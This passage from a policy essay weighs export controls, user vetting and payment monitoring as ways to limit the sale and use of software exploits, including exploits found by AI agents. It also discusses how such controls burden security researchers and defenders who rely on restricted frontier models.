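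Vetting users suits this problem better than export controls do, because a laboratory can see what its users do and cut them off. But someone can steal a vetted user's password, and an employee of a vetted company can misuse the model, as Williams misused his access to his employer's network. Laboratories also have trouble controlling the models themselves. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that in November Anthropic postponed its next model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and said it might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

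All of these restrictions work only for a limited time, because open-weight models soon catch up with the restricted ones. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Restricting the best models therefore delays attackers for months rather than years. The delay is useful only if defenders have access to those models and use the time to find and fix flaws.

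### Licences and payments when agents trade

A licence requirement applies to people and companies, so an owner can't avoid it by letting an agent make the sale. The US rule depends on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, and export law counts deliberately ignoring warning signs as knowledge. An owner who chose not to read the agent's messages would therefore have a poor defence.

A seller would also need to find out who a buyer's agent works for. The US rule treats anyone acting for a government as a government customer, so it still applies when an intelligence service buys through a front company. The seller could insist on a signed credential that links the agent to a company, have a bank or identity service confirm who owns that company, and ask for the name of the final customer. These checks would prevent careless sales, but they would be less useful against a front company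 with genuine papers, or against a buyer who sends 20 agents from 20 companies to each buy one part of an exploit chain.

Identity checks also do nothing about a willing seller such as Williams, whose buyer made no secret of its Russian government customers.

Payment services look like a better point of control for deals between strangers. A bank can refuse to pay a sanctioned broker without working out whether an exploit is a controlled item, so payment controls can cover the bare exploits that the export rule leaves out. There are also far fewer banks and cryptocurrency exchanges than researchers. Exploit sellers often get paid in instalments, which gives a bank several chances to notice. As an illustration, if each payment independently had a 10% chance of raising an alarm, a single payment would go unnoticed 90% of the time, but a first payment and 12 monthly ones would all go unnoticed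 only about 25% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a seller who has found a safe way to be paid is likely to keep using it.

*US Sanctions Russian Firm Over Crypto-Funded Trade Secret Theft* (Catenaa, 2026) reports that Williams received cryptocurrency, and an agent could pay that way without involving a bank. Sellers usually have to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money to buy something like a house, and the exchange can ask where it came from, though a false invoice for consulting might satisfy it. Payment controls would also do little to stop a government from buying from contractors in its own country, and they would not stop someone whose agent finds and uses a flaw without buying it. That person's only payment may be for the AI model, so prevention would again depend on the laboratory's vetting.

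### What controls cost defenders

The person who finds a software flaw, the maintainer who fixes it and the companies that use the software are often in different countries, so broad controls can disrupt security research even before anyone enforces them. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Japan in which researchers demonstrate flaws in phones so that makers can fix them. The contest's organiser said HP was worried about the Wassenaar rules.

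The 2017 exemptions removed much of that problem. Under the US rule, a researcher can send an exploit privately to a foreign software maker without a licence. The 2021 version of the rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015, which suggests that most objectors were satisfied or had given up.

The rule still imposes some burdens. One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers and bug hunters worked for a government before talking to them, which would discourage cooperation. The Commerce Department replied that without the check, governments of concern could get controlled items through people acting for them, and that the rule covers too little to interfere much with legitimate work. Others wanted the exemption to cover researchers who exchange information without fixing a specific flaw. The department answered that much of what they described,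 such as naming a vulnerable product or describing attackers' methods, doesn't need a licence.

These replies are mostly convincing for a conversation between two experts, but may be less so for an AI agent that sends detailed findings to hundreds of people a day. Reports to maintainers would be exempt, but the agent's owner would have to make sure it didn't also send controlled know-how to a researcher working for a listed government.

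Controls on models can harm defenders much more, because they remove a tool defenders use every day. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports complaints that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage. The partial exemption on 26 June helped US organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that defenders have a temporary advantage and that governments should help them get advanced AI while it lasts.

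Nationality is also a poor test of who is dangerous. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, lives in Sweden, but his software runs on a great many American computers. If Anthropic had been able to apply the June order exactly as written, Stenberg would have needed a licence to check his own code with Fable 5, while an American criminal could have kept an account. Vetting people by the software they maintain or the networks they protect would take more work, but it would give Stenberg access and give the company a reason to refuse the criminal.
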